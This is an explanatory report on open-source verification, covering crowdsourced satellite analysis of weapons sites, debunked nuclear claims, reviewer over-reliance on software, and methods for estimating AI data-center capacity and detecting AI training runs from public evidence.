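Open-source researchers can't send inspectors to a suspected weapons site, so they have to find their own mistakes before they publish. Most ask colleagues or outside experts to review the evidence. Some also buy another image, or work with a journalist who asks the government concerned for comment. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) in Monterey tried a more ambitious approach with Geo4Nonpro, a website where a selected crowd of experts labeled satellite images.

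### A crowd of invited experts

The center opened the site in April 2016. Melissa Hanham wrote in *Announcing Geo4Nonpro!* (2016) that the team wanted rocket scientists, architects and hydrologists as well as the usual policy specialists. Hanham, Lewis and colleagues (2018) reported in *Geo4Nonpro 2.0* that the center invited 526 experts and that 237 people joined in the first year, or 45% of the number invited.

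The second version of the site, from June 2018, worked like this:

1. A person who wanted to join emailed the center. A staff member did a basic check and sent a password.
2. The new member opened the map of a site, which showed everyone's pins, and could lay up to two satellite images over it.
3. To label something, the member clicked on it and typed a note, with a link to a source if there was one.

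The check did not keep out beginners. The most active member working on images of a bombed research center in Syria placed nearly 30 pins and claimed to be a high-school junior. But beginners could be useful. In an image of Iran's Shahrud missile-test site, a new member soon spotted fresh ground scarring at a possible test stand for rocket engines, although the staff had cropped the image so closely that there was little else to look at.

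Members could not reply to each other's pins. The team hoped to add comment threads, but the 2018 report describes no method for settling disagreements, such as a vote or a staff decision. Members also saw existing pins when they opened a map, unless they switched them off, so if ten people agreed on a label, the other nine may only have been following the first. If a building had no pin, several experts might have looked at it and found nothing unusual, or nobody might have looked.

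Low participation was the biggest problem. A weapons storage site near Homs, Syria, received one pin, and a group of North Korean missile plants received a handful. When the center posted images of Kangson, the suspected North Korean enrichment plant, members could not add pins for a couple of days, possibly because of heavy traffic. No outside expert had labeled the radar image of North Korea's nuclear test site by the time of the report. The team also considered the crowd too small to provide training data for machine learning.

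Kangson is the find most often linked to the platform. *Remote Sensing Sleuths Suss Out WMDs*, a promotional page from NV5 Geospatial, the company behind the platform's second version, calls it the biggest find on the site. But Lewis's small team had already located the plant, partly from clues such as a walled compound with few entrances, good apartment buildings for skilled workers, and monuments to visits by North Korea's leaders. The center released the images on Geo4Nonpro when The Diplomat published the story, too late for most members to object. An intelligence source of the journalist Ankit Panda had confirmed the location before publication.

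Hanham had planned to have a team inside the center analyze every site separately, to see whether the crowd did better. The 2018 report contains no results from that comparison. The center ran at least 21 campaigns before the project ended in 2020, according to CNS's *Geo4Nonpro Project* (2020), and no longer hosts the website.

### A suspected centrifuge plant in Tehran

A few analysts checked a claim about Iran much more thoroughly, because they could compare several kinds of evidence. In early 2015, while Iran was negotiating limits on its nuclear program with six world powers, an exiled opposition group called the National Council of Resistance of Iran announced that the country was secretly enriching uranium in Tehran. The group said the plant was beneath the premises of Matiran, a company that makes passports and identity cards, in four narrow underground halls built between 2004 and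 2008. As evidence, it showed a satellite image and a photograph of a heavy door, which it said had a lead lining to trap radiation.

The claim deserved to be taken seriously because, as the Institute for Science and International Security notes, the same group's 2002 allegation about a secret site near Natanz had turned out to be true.

Lewis reports in *Overview* that Google Earth had 30 pictures of the site, including seven from the years of the alleged construction. On flat ground, builders usually dig a pit, put up the structure and cover it with earth, as Iran did at Natanz. None of the pictures showed a pit. Baxter (2015), in *Background on False Lavizan-3 Story*, found the ground unchanged since 2004. This is strong evidence against the alleged construction. Seven images in about five years leave gaps of many months, but digging such a pit takes a long time and leaves disturbed ground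 behind.

The images also showed no ventilation, electrical substation or truck entrance, and no bare patches where warm air had melted the snow. A large plant would normally have most of these, but a small laboratory might not. Baxter's argument about delivery trucks is weak. No motor vehicle appeared on the grounds in more than a dozen images, and Baxter thought it odd that nobody had ever spotted a delivery truck. But a card factory needs deliveries too, so the images probably missed some. If a truck were there 5% of the time, there would be a 54% chance that 12 images taken at random all missed it.

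Tamara Patton, a researcher who had studied at the Middlebury Institute, built 3D computer models of known centrifuge plants in Iran and North Korea. These plants need a lot of space around the centrifuges for control systems and for the equipment that feeds uranium gas in and takes it out. The four narrow halls the group described would not have left enough space. Because the comparison relies on that description, it counts against the group's account but can't rule out a hidden workshop with a different layout.

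Analysts found the same picture of the door on the website of an Iranian company that makes doors for bank vaults. The full image shows windows, so the door was not underground. Its metadata, the information that cameras and software store in the file, matched that of the company's other publicity photographs, as Lewis explains in *Metadata*. The metadata did not include a location, but analysts matched the photographs to a warehouse outside Tehran. An enrichment plant also does not need lead-lined doors, since uranium gives off little penetrating radiation.

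Someone had uploaded four GPS tracks to OpenStreetMap, a public map made by volunteers, showing trips to and from the site on consecutive days in 2014. The tracks ran straight past the places where the group had described roadblocks. Lewis wrote to the traveler, who replied that the site made identity documents and that foreign contractors visited regularly. Lewis then used social media to confirm that the traveler was a real person who worked for a maker of serialization machines. This was good evidence that the card factory was genuine, but weaker evidence about the basement, since visitors see only what their hosts show them.

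In *Commercial Satellite Imagery*, Lewis gave a level of confidence for each conclusion. Lewis had high confidence that the photograph did not show a door at Matiran or one waiting to go there, and moderate confidence about which warehouse building the door was in. The satellite images cast serious doubt on the claim that the site housed a secret centrifuge facility but did not conclusively disprove it, and Lewis concluded that the site "probably does not house" one. That conclusion seems about right, and it is more careful than Lewis's remark elsewhere that the idea was far-fetched, if not ridiculous.

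Lewis published the findings in Foreign Policy, the US government said it didn't believe the group, and attention to the claim faded. A similar scare in 1998 lasted much longer. Someone leaked to The New York Times that US intelligence had found a secret North Korean nuclear plant at Kumchang-ri, and the public had no way to check. American inspectors eventually visited and found that the site was unsuitable for a reactor or a plant for extracting plutonium. Lewis partly credits open-source work for the better outcome in 2015, although the US government may have had its own reasons to reject the claim.

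### What each check catches

For the Stanley Center's *Feeling the Burden* (2022), researchers interviewed 20 analysts and 8 journalists who work with open-source material. The Stanley Center is an American policy organization. Most of the interviewees described some kind of review before publication, inside or outside their own organization. The common checks catch different mistakes:

| Check | Catches | Lets through |
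|---|---|---|
| Second analyst | one person's slip or misreading | an assumption that both analysts share |
| Technical specialist | a claimed purpose that doesn't fit the equipment or layout | a wrong place or date, or an unusual design |
| Newly ordered image | something temporary, such as a shadow or a parked truck | a wrong idea of what a permanent building is for |
| Different sensor | a false detection that only one sensor produces | anything neither sensor records, such as ownership |
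| Journal review | unclear methods and conclusions that don't follow | errors in the images or the list of known sites, which reviewers rarely recheck |
| Journalist seeking comment | an innocent explanation known to people at the site | a false denial, or silence |

A second analyst is most useful when they form an opinion before hearing the first analyst's. But analysts usually ask peers whose methods they trust, and those peers are more likely to share their assumptions. Reviewers can also reject a correct finding, as Fabian Hinz's colleagues did at first with the Saudi missile factory. Skilled reviewers are also scarce. The Federation of American Scientists writes in *Training the next generation of nuclear analysts* that it can take years to become highly competent.

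A technical specialist can catch mistakes that a second analyst without the same expertise might repeat. For example, an Israeli television station broadcast a satellite image of what looked like an enormous missile on a launch pad in Iran. Modeling the pad showed that the object could not have been a rocket because it stood on the wrong side of the gantry, the movable tower that surrounds a rocket during assembly. According to Lewis, it was an elevator.

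A different sensor can fill a gap as well as expose an error. At Shahrud, radar images showed heavy vehicles working at night, and ordinary images taken soon afterward showed disturbed soil of the kind an engine test leaves. Together they were stronger evidence of a test than either was alone, as was also true of the two sensors used to study fishing fleets off North Korea. But radar has limits too. At North Korea's nuclear test site, it showed damage at the tunnel entrances more clearly than ordinary images did, but trees prevented an accurate measurement of any explosion deeper inside.

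The Missouri team treated a difference of about two sites as statistically significant, and its paper still passed journal review. Reviewers could have caught this from the text alone, but they would have had to look at the images to find a mislabeled site.

If reviewers see only the software's candidates, these checks can't catch a site that the software left out. All six of Missouri's reviewers missed a real site because the clustering program had discarded it. Somebody has to search part of the remaining land as well. At the pace of Missouri's students, searching a random tenth of the area would have taken about six hours, with a one-in-ten chance of including the missed site. Holding known sites out of training, as Missouri did, is a better test, but only for types of site that people already know.

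### A film set mistaken for concealment

In 2021 Fox News reported suspicious activity near Sanjarian, a former Iranian nuclear weapons site. The analysis came from a group called The Intel Lab, with support from a consultant to the Institute for Science and International Security. In an image from January 18, the analysts saw a cover over an excavated area about 100 m from the site and thought it was meant to hide something.

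A spokesman for Iran's mission to the United Nations pointed out that a television crew had been filming a series at Sanjarian, and footage from the series showed the same trenches. On June 14 the institute admitted in *Just What is Going on at Sanjarian?* (Albright and Burkhard, 2021) that it had not vetted the report as well as it should have and that the claim about concealment was wrong.

The correction was clear but not prominent, because Albright and Burkhard begin by accusing others of spreading falsehoods and make the admission several paragraphs later. They then ask whether the filming might have been part of a cover-up, and say they don't know. Iranian documents record 136 tests at the main site in seven months, related to the development of nuclear weapon parts. That gives them a good reason to want the site inspected, but it did not make the cover suspicious.

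Another satellite image would probably not have prevented the mistake. By late March the cover was gone, but the trenches beneath it zigzagged, a pattern the institute says is common at explosives storage sites. Iran's explanation was more useful because the analysts could test it against the television series. If a reporter had obtained the explanation before publication, the analysts could have done so then. Iran's spokesman used the error to dismiss the whole report and did not mention the site's history.

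### How much reviewers rely on the software

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of mistake people can make when they rely too much on software. They may accept a wrong suggestion, or miss something because the software didn't flag it. Researchers call this over-reliance automation bias.

The closest recent experiment concerns military targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Each person made an identification alone, then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change the answer, so the experiment showed directly whether the advice changed someone's mind. The cadets were less prone to over-reliance than the public and trusted the algorithm more appropriately.

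Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training helped, but say they can't prove it. The cadets also took the survey later than the public, in May 2025, and people may have learned more about AI in between. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to finish the survey, so it can't show what happens to a reviewer who has spent hours on a long list of candidates.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI had suggested. They were less likely to fix a wrong label if fixing it took extra work, or if they had a favorable view of AI. On Missouri's web page, rejecting a candidate took no more work than accepting it, since each took one keystroke.

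Experts may be less vulnerable to automation bias than these results suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. The four that did not all used experts on tasks that suited their work. Many of the nine paid online workers to do unfamiliar tasks, and those workers had little reason to be careful.

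No one appears to have published an experiment in 2025 or 2026 that measured whether people rely too much on software when they review the candidates it flags in satellite images. The Missouri results from 2017 give a rough indication. Six reviewers each saw 15 real sites and 2,064 false alarms. Across all six reviewers, they accepted 3 of 12,384 false alarms and rejected 5 of 90 real sites, so they showed almost no tendency to accept whatever the network flagged.

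But that network was wrong more than 99% of the time, so anyone who used it would soon have distrusted it. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research that found people made more of these errors when the software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Missouri's best filter from 2020 was right more than half the time, so its users might be less critical and worse at catching its remaining errors.

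Researchers could measure with little effort how often wrong software scores mislead analysts. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology images, describes counting the cases in which someone gives a correct answer, sees wrong advice from software and switches to it. A satellite team could have analysts judge a few hundred image chips without scores, then reconsider after seeing scores, some of them deliberately wrong. Asking people to decide before they see the software's answer also reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. This takes more time, but a team could do it for the few dozen candidates it might publish.

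### When to withhold a location or warn a government

An accurate finding can still do harm, as the dispute over labeled pictures of American bases shows. When the Stanley Center's interviewers asked analysts about ethics, the analysts tended to describe how carefully they checked their facts. The overwhelming majority said they did not use an ethical framework.

Open Nuclear Network's *Code Of Ethics* (2020) is one of the few written for this field. Its analysts must put accuracy before speed, review each other's work, and correct mistakes promptly and prominently. Where appropriate, they should form a "red team" to try to prove a finding wrong. They should also avoid publishing anything that escalates a conflict. The director has the final say on ethical dilemmas. The code has no specific rule on when to withhold coordinates or warn a government.

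The code followed a 2019 workshop that the network held with the Stanley Center. The center's summary of the workshop, *The Gray Spectrum*, cautions that there is little evidence that codes improve behavior on their own. Participants also proposed a network of reviewers and an ombudsman to investigate complaints. *Navigating Ethical Dilemmas in Open Source Information Analysis* (Laderman, Xu and colleagues, 2022) later proposed a code for both nongovernmental groups and official verification bodies. Training has also begun to cover ethics. The Federation of American Scientists taught it at a camp for more than two dozen new analysts (FAS, 2026).

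Without a fixed rule, analysts have made different choices:

- Two days after the 2011 tsunami in Japan, an analyst obtained an image of the Fukushima nuclear plant that showed much worse damage than the official evacuation zone implied. She had four hours to decide. She sent the information to contacts in several governments and nongovernmental organizations instead of publishing it, because she feared adding to the chaos.
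- An analyst who was tracking a terrorist group in Africa came across a US and allied military operation. A contact asked the analyst not to publish, and the analyst agreed.
- Another analyst found what looked like an undeclared expansion of Iran's nuclear activities and checked with officials, who wanted a delay. The analyst published anyway, and inspectors later got access to the site.

The last two stories come from the Stanley Center's interviews. The center partly fictionalized some of these accounts to protect the people involved, so they are better as illustrations than as evidence of how often such things happen.

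Analysts have the strongest reason to withhold a location when people are in danger and the information will soon be out of date, as with troops on an operation. They have much less reason to withhold the location of a missile base that will stay in place for decades, because readers need the coordinates to check the claim. An analyst who withholds coordinates can still give them to an independent reviewer.

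Warning a government before publishing can prevent harm that an outsider couldn't foresee. But it also gives officials a chance to discourage a story that is merely embarrassing, and secrecy may prevent them from explaining a legitimate objection. The analyst in the Iranian case had to guess that negotiations were under way. Asking officials for specific reasons and agreeing to a short delay seems better than giving them a veto.

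It is harder to decide whether to reveal the clue behind a finding, because explaining it lets others check the work but may also teach the target to hide it. One interviewee pointed out something that a North Korean censor had failed to blur in one frame of a video, and thought this had probably got the censor into serious trouble. Some interviewees checked with intelligence contacts before publishing a sensitive method, but the Stanley Center found that this seemed uncommon.

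## Monitoring AI data centers and military AI from public evidence

An international agreement on AI could limit how much computing capacity a country or company has, how many calculations go into training one model, or what people use AI for. Of these, only capacity is easy to see from above, because large numbers of AI chips need big buildings, a lot of electricity and outdoor cooling equipment. Training runs are harder to see because a data center looks much the same from outside whatever its chips are doing. Banned uses are harder still, since a drone that picks its own targets can look identical to one that doesn't.

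No agreement in force in December 2026 appears to limit computing capacity or AI training. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November, but it sets no common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The same month, governments at a UN conference agreed to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons but did not decide whether the rules will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). For now, outside researchers can compare their estimates only with proposed limits.

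### What the proposed limits mean in hardware

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for controlling AI through its hardware. Four of them give numerical thresholds. The strictest would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor any group of more than about 16 Nvidia H100s, which are common AI chips. Two others would ban only runs above 10^27 operations, a threshold a thousand times higher.

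The table converts these limits into data center sizes. An "H100-equivalent" is the computing capacity of one H100, whatever the actual chip. The table assumes that a chip achieves 40% of the H100's top speed of about 2 × 10^15 eight-bit operations per second. The power and cooling figures for the three smaller sizes come from Koopmanschap and Barten.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from above | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^25 | Time for 10^27 |
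|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | ordinary air-conditioning units | 5 months | 4 years | 400 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | chillers like those on a hospital | 15 days | 5 months | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or a large chiller plant | 1.5 days | 15 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | long rows of towers or chillers | 3.5 hours | 1.5 days | 5 months |

Finishing a run of 10^27 operations in a reasonable time would require a site that is hard to miss, so satellites could help monitor a limit set at that level. But a run of 10^24 operations would take two weeks in a building that resembles a supermarket.

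### From a rooftop to a number of chips

The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry. According to its *Methodology*, the group finds sites mainly through company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media. For example, a New York Times article led its researchers to Amazon data centers in Mississippi. They knew only the county, so they searched it in Google Earth, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They also find some sites by accident. While looking for part of a Meta data center, they came across Amazon and Microsoft data centers.

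So people find the sites, usually with a tip, and the method for estimating capacity starts from there:

1. Analysts confirm that the building is a data center. They look for cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and a substation that connects the site to the grid. A warehouse can be just as large, but it has trucks and loading bays around its edges.
2. They identify the type of cooling equipment, count the units and measure the fans. A statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of products, estimates how much heat each unit can remove.
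3. They add up the units and divide by an overhead factor, because the equipment also removes heat from lights and power supplies. The result is the IT power, the electricity that the computers can use.
4. If the owner hasn't named the chips, they infer the likeliest type from what the owner was buying at the time. They then divide the IT power by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network.
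5. They multiply the number of chips by the speed of each and convert the total into H100-equivalents.

At a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m wide. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, equivalent to about 212 MW by the industry's usual conversion.

Permits are also useful where the images are ambiguous. Diesel generators pollute the air, so an American data center normally needs an air-quality permit, which often lists the number and size of its generators. Owners often install enough backup generators to run the whole site, though Epoch warns that this is less often true of the largest sites. The researchers had six estimates of the total power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

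In the two cases where Epoch learned the true cooling capacity, its model was almost exactly right. Where Epoch had a different reference value, the model's estimates were 77% to 118% of that value. But Epoch had adjusted the model using the reference data, so the model would probably be less accurate on new sites. Estimates based on product specifications alone could be off by up to a factor of two in either direction. Epoch's broader analysis suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the estimate is 100 MW, there would be an 80% chance that the true value is between 71 and 140 MW.

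The largest errors come from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch first mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, although it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

As of December 3, 2026, Epoch estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The missing capacity may include many sites below 100 MW, which get less news coverage.

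### Huawei's data center at Horinger

In November 2026, Epoch published a study of one of China's largest AI data centers, Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the campus has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Builders openly began clearing land for the campus in October 2023, after an official ceremony. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings, but those in the North zone have far fewer cooling towers. Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone probably doesn't house powerful AI chips, so they left it out of their estimate. Four buildings in the other zones looked complete, and the cooling model put their total IT power at 286 MW.

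A finished building may still be empty, so the researchers looked for signs that the cooling was running. One sign was water vapor above the towers. Another was a colored "ghost" beside a fan, which appears because a satellite records different colors at slightly different moments and a moving blade is in a different place each time. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the dates:

| Date | What the images showed | Estimated H100-equivalents in use |
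|---|---|---|
| June 11, 2025 | Building 1 complete, fans moving | 19,000 |
| March 5, 2026 | vapor over Building 1, crane still over Building 4 | 19,000 |
| May 12, 2026 | Building 4 complete, fans moving, cars outside | 41,000 |
| August 18, 2026 | Building 5 complete, fans moving | 81,000 |

The fourth building had shown no sign of operation by then, and Epoch expected it to start in December.

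The 90% confidence interval for the total of 81,000 runs from 36,000 to 141,000. Even if the figure for Colossus 2 were exact, Horinger would have between about 3% and 12% of its capacity. The existence of a large gap is therefore much more certain than the 7% figure. That figure also compares two sites rather than two countries, and Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese data centers probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

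Two of the most important inputs did not come from the images. One is how full the buildings are. Epoch multiplies their 286 MW capacity by about 76%, the reported share of server racks in use across the whole Horinger area, to get about 216 MW. If the three operating buildings were full, they would have about 107,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000.

The other is the type of chip. Cottier and Bye inferred from Huawei's sales that the site mostly uses its Ascend 910C, assuming a four-month delay between sale and use. The three operating buildings have an estimated 170 MW of IT power, which could run roughly 170,000 H100s by Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb of about 1 kW each. That is above the top of Epoch's interval. But Huawei is unlikely to fill its own flagship site with a competitor's chips, and its documents describe Huawei servers there. The type of chip is less certain at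 other Chinese sites. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, and satellite images of roofs can't show which sites received them.

The researchers checked their result against Huawei's total chip sales. If their estimate is right, by August Horinger had used 11% of all the 910C chips sold by the end of March, which is plausible. The check could have exposed an impossible estimate, but it isn't independent, because the researchers had also used the sales figures to help choose the chips for their estimate. No inspector has published a chip count for Horinger.

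Whether such an estimate could show a violation depends on the limit. Horinger's interval corresponds to about 0.7 to 2.8 × 10^20 eight-bit operations per second. One of the eight proposals would cap capacity at 10^19, and the estimate could show a violation of that cap because even the low end of the interval is seven times higher. Another would cap it at 10^20, which is inside the interval, so the estimate couldn't show whether capacity exceeded the cap.

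### Comparing images with what companies say

Satellite images are more useful for testing a specific claim about construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives an example from Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. On April 21, 2025, the builder, Khazna, reported that the data center's steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier, on April 3, shows unfinished foundations, and parts of the foundation were still bare in an image from August 22. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but later moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

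*Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, from Tom's Hardware, reports a similar discrepancy. Satellite images suggested that the site had only 350 MW of cooling at the time, despite claims of 1 gigawatt of capacity.

The closest outsiders have come to monitoring a numerical limit at an AI data center was in Memphis, Tennessee. According to the Federation, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus site, but photographs from a commissioned flight showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra ones. It later received approval for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12.

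The monitoring worked because the permit specified a number of turbines, the turbines stood outdoors, and the site's location was publicly known. The decisive picture was taken from an airplane, though the Federation says a satellite could have taken it. A limit on chips would be harder to monitor this way because nobody can count chips from the air.

### Software that looks for data centers

The Federation describes automated detection of data centers as "primarily conceptual at present" and doubts that analysts can reliably find even large ones from images alone. Two recent tests are somewhat more encouraging, but neither is a full search.

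The first is a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). They give no false-alarm rate, and they acknowledge that their 10 MW limit depends on this one analysis. Four small sites are too few to show where detection starts to fail.

In *Infra-Bench CLS*, Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test. They collected 18,756 satellite images of infrastructure around the world, including airports, power plants and data centers, and had neural networks sort them by type. The images were free ones from European satellites, with 10 m pixels, and each covered 600 by 600 m. The best F1 score for data centers was 77.6%, the third highest of the ten types reported. Several kinds of power facility scored below 50%.

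That is a good result for such coarse images, but the networks had an easier task than searching for data centers. Every image was centered on a known piece of infrastructure, so the networks never had to rule out a farm, a forest or an ordinary warehouse. Covering Earth's land would take about 400 million images of this size. If a network wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, people would have to review 400,000 false alarms. The labels came from OpenStreetMap, a map made by volunteers, so the test may reveal little about how well the networks detect data centers that volunteers haven't noticed.

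Guthrie and colleagues did take the sensible precaution of dividing the world into squares 200 km wide and keeping all the images from a square in the same group, so a network couldn't train on one building and be tested on its neighbor. They note that 46.5% of the images ended up in a different group than under a random split, and take this as a sign that a random split would have leaked information. But any two unrelated splits with their proportions (70%, 15% and 15%) would differ for 46.5% of the images by chance, so the figure isn't evidence of leakage.

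No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report both recall and false alarms for a network that searched a whole region for data centers. Researchers could run such a network on images of a Chinese province and have people review the candidates, as the Missouri team did with missile sites. Epoch's list would provide some ground truth, but mostly for sites that their owners had announced.

### What the chips are doing

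A confirmed data center may have nothing to do with AI, and Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others. They suggest using thermal images to tell whether a data center is in use, since chips that run constantly may keep it within a narrow temperature range all day.

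Thermal images can show that a data center is active but not what it is used for, the same weakness they had at Yongbyon. In December 2025, SatVu (2025) published a thermal image of a large data center in Texas, detailed enough to show activity in its cooling systems and substations. The site belongs to a bitcoin-mining company. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of at least 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a total capacity of about 10 GW.

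It is harder still to tell from outside whether AI chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. An instrument on the site could tell by measuring power use. In large training runs, thousands of chips typically calculate in step and then exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a program that follows this rhythm even when its pace drifts. On simulated data, the program detected at least 96% of training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%, provided the operator wasn't trying to hide them.

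They also tried eight ways of hiding training. The only one that worked was to vary the amount of work in each step to an extreme degree. It concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the program still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small experiments, operators using this method also needed roughly two to four times as much computing to train an equally good model.

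The method still needs to be tested at a real data center. It also requires a meter that takes at least two readings a second, and permission from an operator or government to install it. A satellite that photographs the site a few times a day can't record the rhythm.

Operators can also spread their computing across many sites. Epoch counts buildings less than about 10 km apart as one data center, whether or not a network connects them. If a company trained one model at ten sites in different provinces, an outsider might find all ten without learning that they were used for the same model. If each site were small enough, the outsider might not find any of them.

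For the same reason, a data center's capacity is a poor guide to the size of a training run. The owner may divide the chips among several models, experiments and customers. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Outsiders can't check this, but Anthropic knows how much computation it used, while the people making public estimates were guessing.

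Kaplan's figure also weakens the case for relying on satellites. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, about the smallest that satellites can reliably detect, could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about five months. The models Kaplan described were among the most capable of the year, and the two proposals with limits of 10^27 would have allowed all of them.

### A Chinese collection of warship pictures

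Outside researchers have even less evidence about military AI than about data centers, whose buildings are visible in satellite images. In August 2023, researchers at the University of California's Berkeley Risk and Security Lab found a set of training images on a public website. The dataset was called Zhousidun, the Chinese name for the American Aegis combat system. It contained 608 pictures, mostly of American destroyers, with boxes drawn around each ship's radars and missile launchers. The account name suggested a link to ShanghaiTech University.

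In *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities*, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) used the images to estimate how well such a system might work. They trained YOLOv8, a widely used detection program, on 557 of the images and tested it on the other 51. It scored 0.926 on a 0-to-1 measure that combines precision and recall over a range of confidence thresholds.

Most of the pictures came from the internet, including press photographs and poor screenshots from Google Earth. The test pictures were of the same kind, so the researchers built a 3D model of a destroyer at sea and rendered it from many angles.

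| Test images | Overall score | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 pictures from the collection | 0.926 | not given | not given |
| Computer model, all angles | 0.45 | 26% | 87% |
| Computer model, from the side and above | 0.49 | 31% | 86% |
| Computer model, from almost overhead | 0.34 | 18% | 92% |

When viewing from a satellite's angle, the detector was usually right when it reported a radar or launcher, but it missed more than four out of five of them. Gupta and colleagues concluded that militaries would be unlikely to use a detector this weak, but that it would be a good start for anyone who could add a few better images.

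The detector is probably a little better than the results suggest. A score of 0.34 means that recall reaches at least about 34% at some lower confidence threshold. A user may also need to find only one part to locate the ship. If a picture shows four parts and the detector has an 18% chance of finding each one independently, it will find at least one 55% of the time. The chances probably aren't independent, though, since a bad angle affects all the parts. The detector was also trained on photographs, so the artificial look of the computer model may have caused some of its errors.

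The 0.926 score is probably too high, because the researchers report the best result from any point during training and seem to have measured it on the same 51 pictures. With so few pictures, picking the best point can raise the score by luck.

Neither number is much evidence of what the Chinese navy can do. Gupta and colleagues say that a university researcher, a navy computer scientist or an undergraduate hoping to impress an employer could have assembled the collection. They reasonably assume that a military would use much the same public software, but a navy would also have its own images, and they stress that differences in performance now come mostly from data. The experiment measured what someone could do with these 608 images, and a navy with better ones could do more.

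The method also depended on a collection that the researchers think somebody published by accident. An agreement banning a military use of AI couldn't rely on more such accidents, and a government that had read the study would probably be more careful.

### What the proposals ask of satellites

Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would use satellites, in each case to find undeclared data centers. Inspectors, cameras and devices on or near the chips would monitor declared sites, and a registry would track new chips from the factory to the building where they end up.

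The registry would leave less for satellites to find. AI chips come from only a few factories, so if an agreement tracked every new chip, the search would mainly have to find chips hidden before tracking began. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate in which Epoch traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. They expect further work to trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million untraced, which is still enough for ten data centers with 100,000 chips each.

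The proposals don't rely on satellites alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes using ordinary and infrared images, especially in combination with inspections of suspicious sites. For computing spread over small sites, it suggests that whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still be effective. It also borrows a check from the IAEA, whose inspectors compare a plant with its design documents. In a data center, the same check could reveal a hidden room.

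Scher and Thiergart consider satellite monitoring highly feasible and ready within a year, but they list it under national intelligence. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison has no category for independent researchers. The Federation of American Scientists comes closest to giving outsiders a role. It recommends that civil society groups use images to hold data center developers to their legal obligations, and that international organizations use satellite images as one way to verify a future agreement.

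The best argument for satellites is that a government can't stop them from passing overhead, though it can refuse inspectors, keep aircraft out of its airspace and withhold electricity records. Large data centers also take a long time to build. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the Abilene project at about two years of construction, a few thousand workers and an area larger than 450 soccer fields. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, Epoch argues that the enormous chillers these sites need are hard to hide.

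AI data centers are easy to spot when nobody tries to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if someone did try, nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger size would be difficult to conceal. For example, a government could put a data center underground or inside an existing factory that already has cooling towers. Scher and Thiergart suggest adding sensors that detect underground construction, but outside researchers are unlikely to have them.

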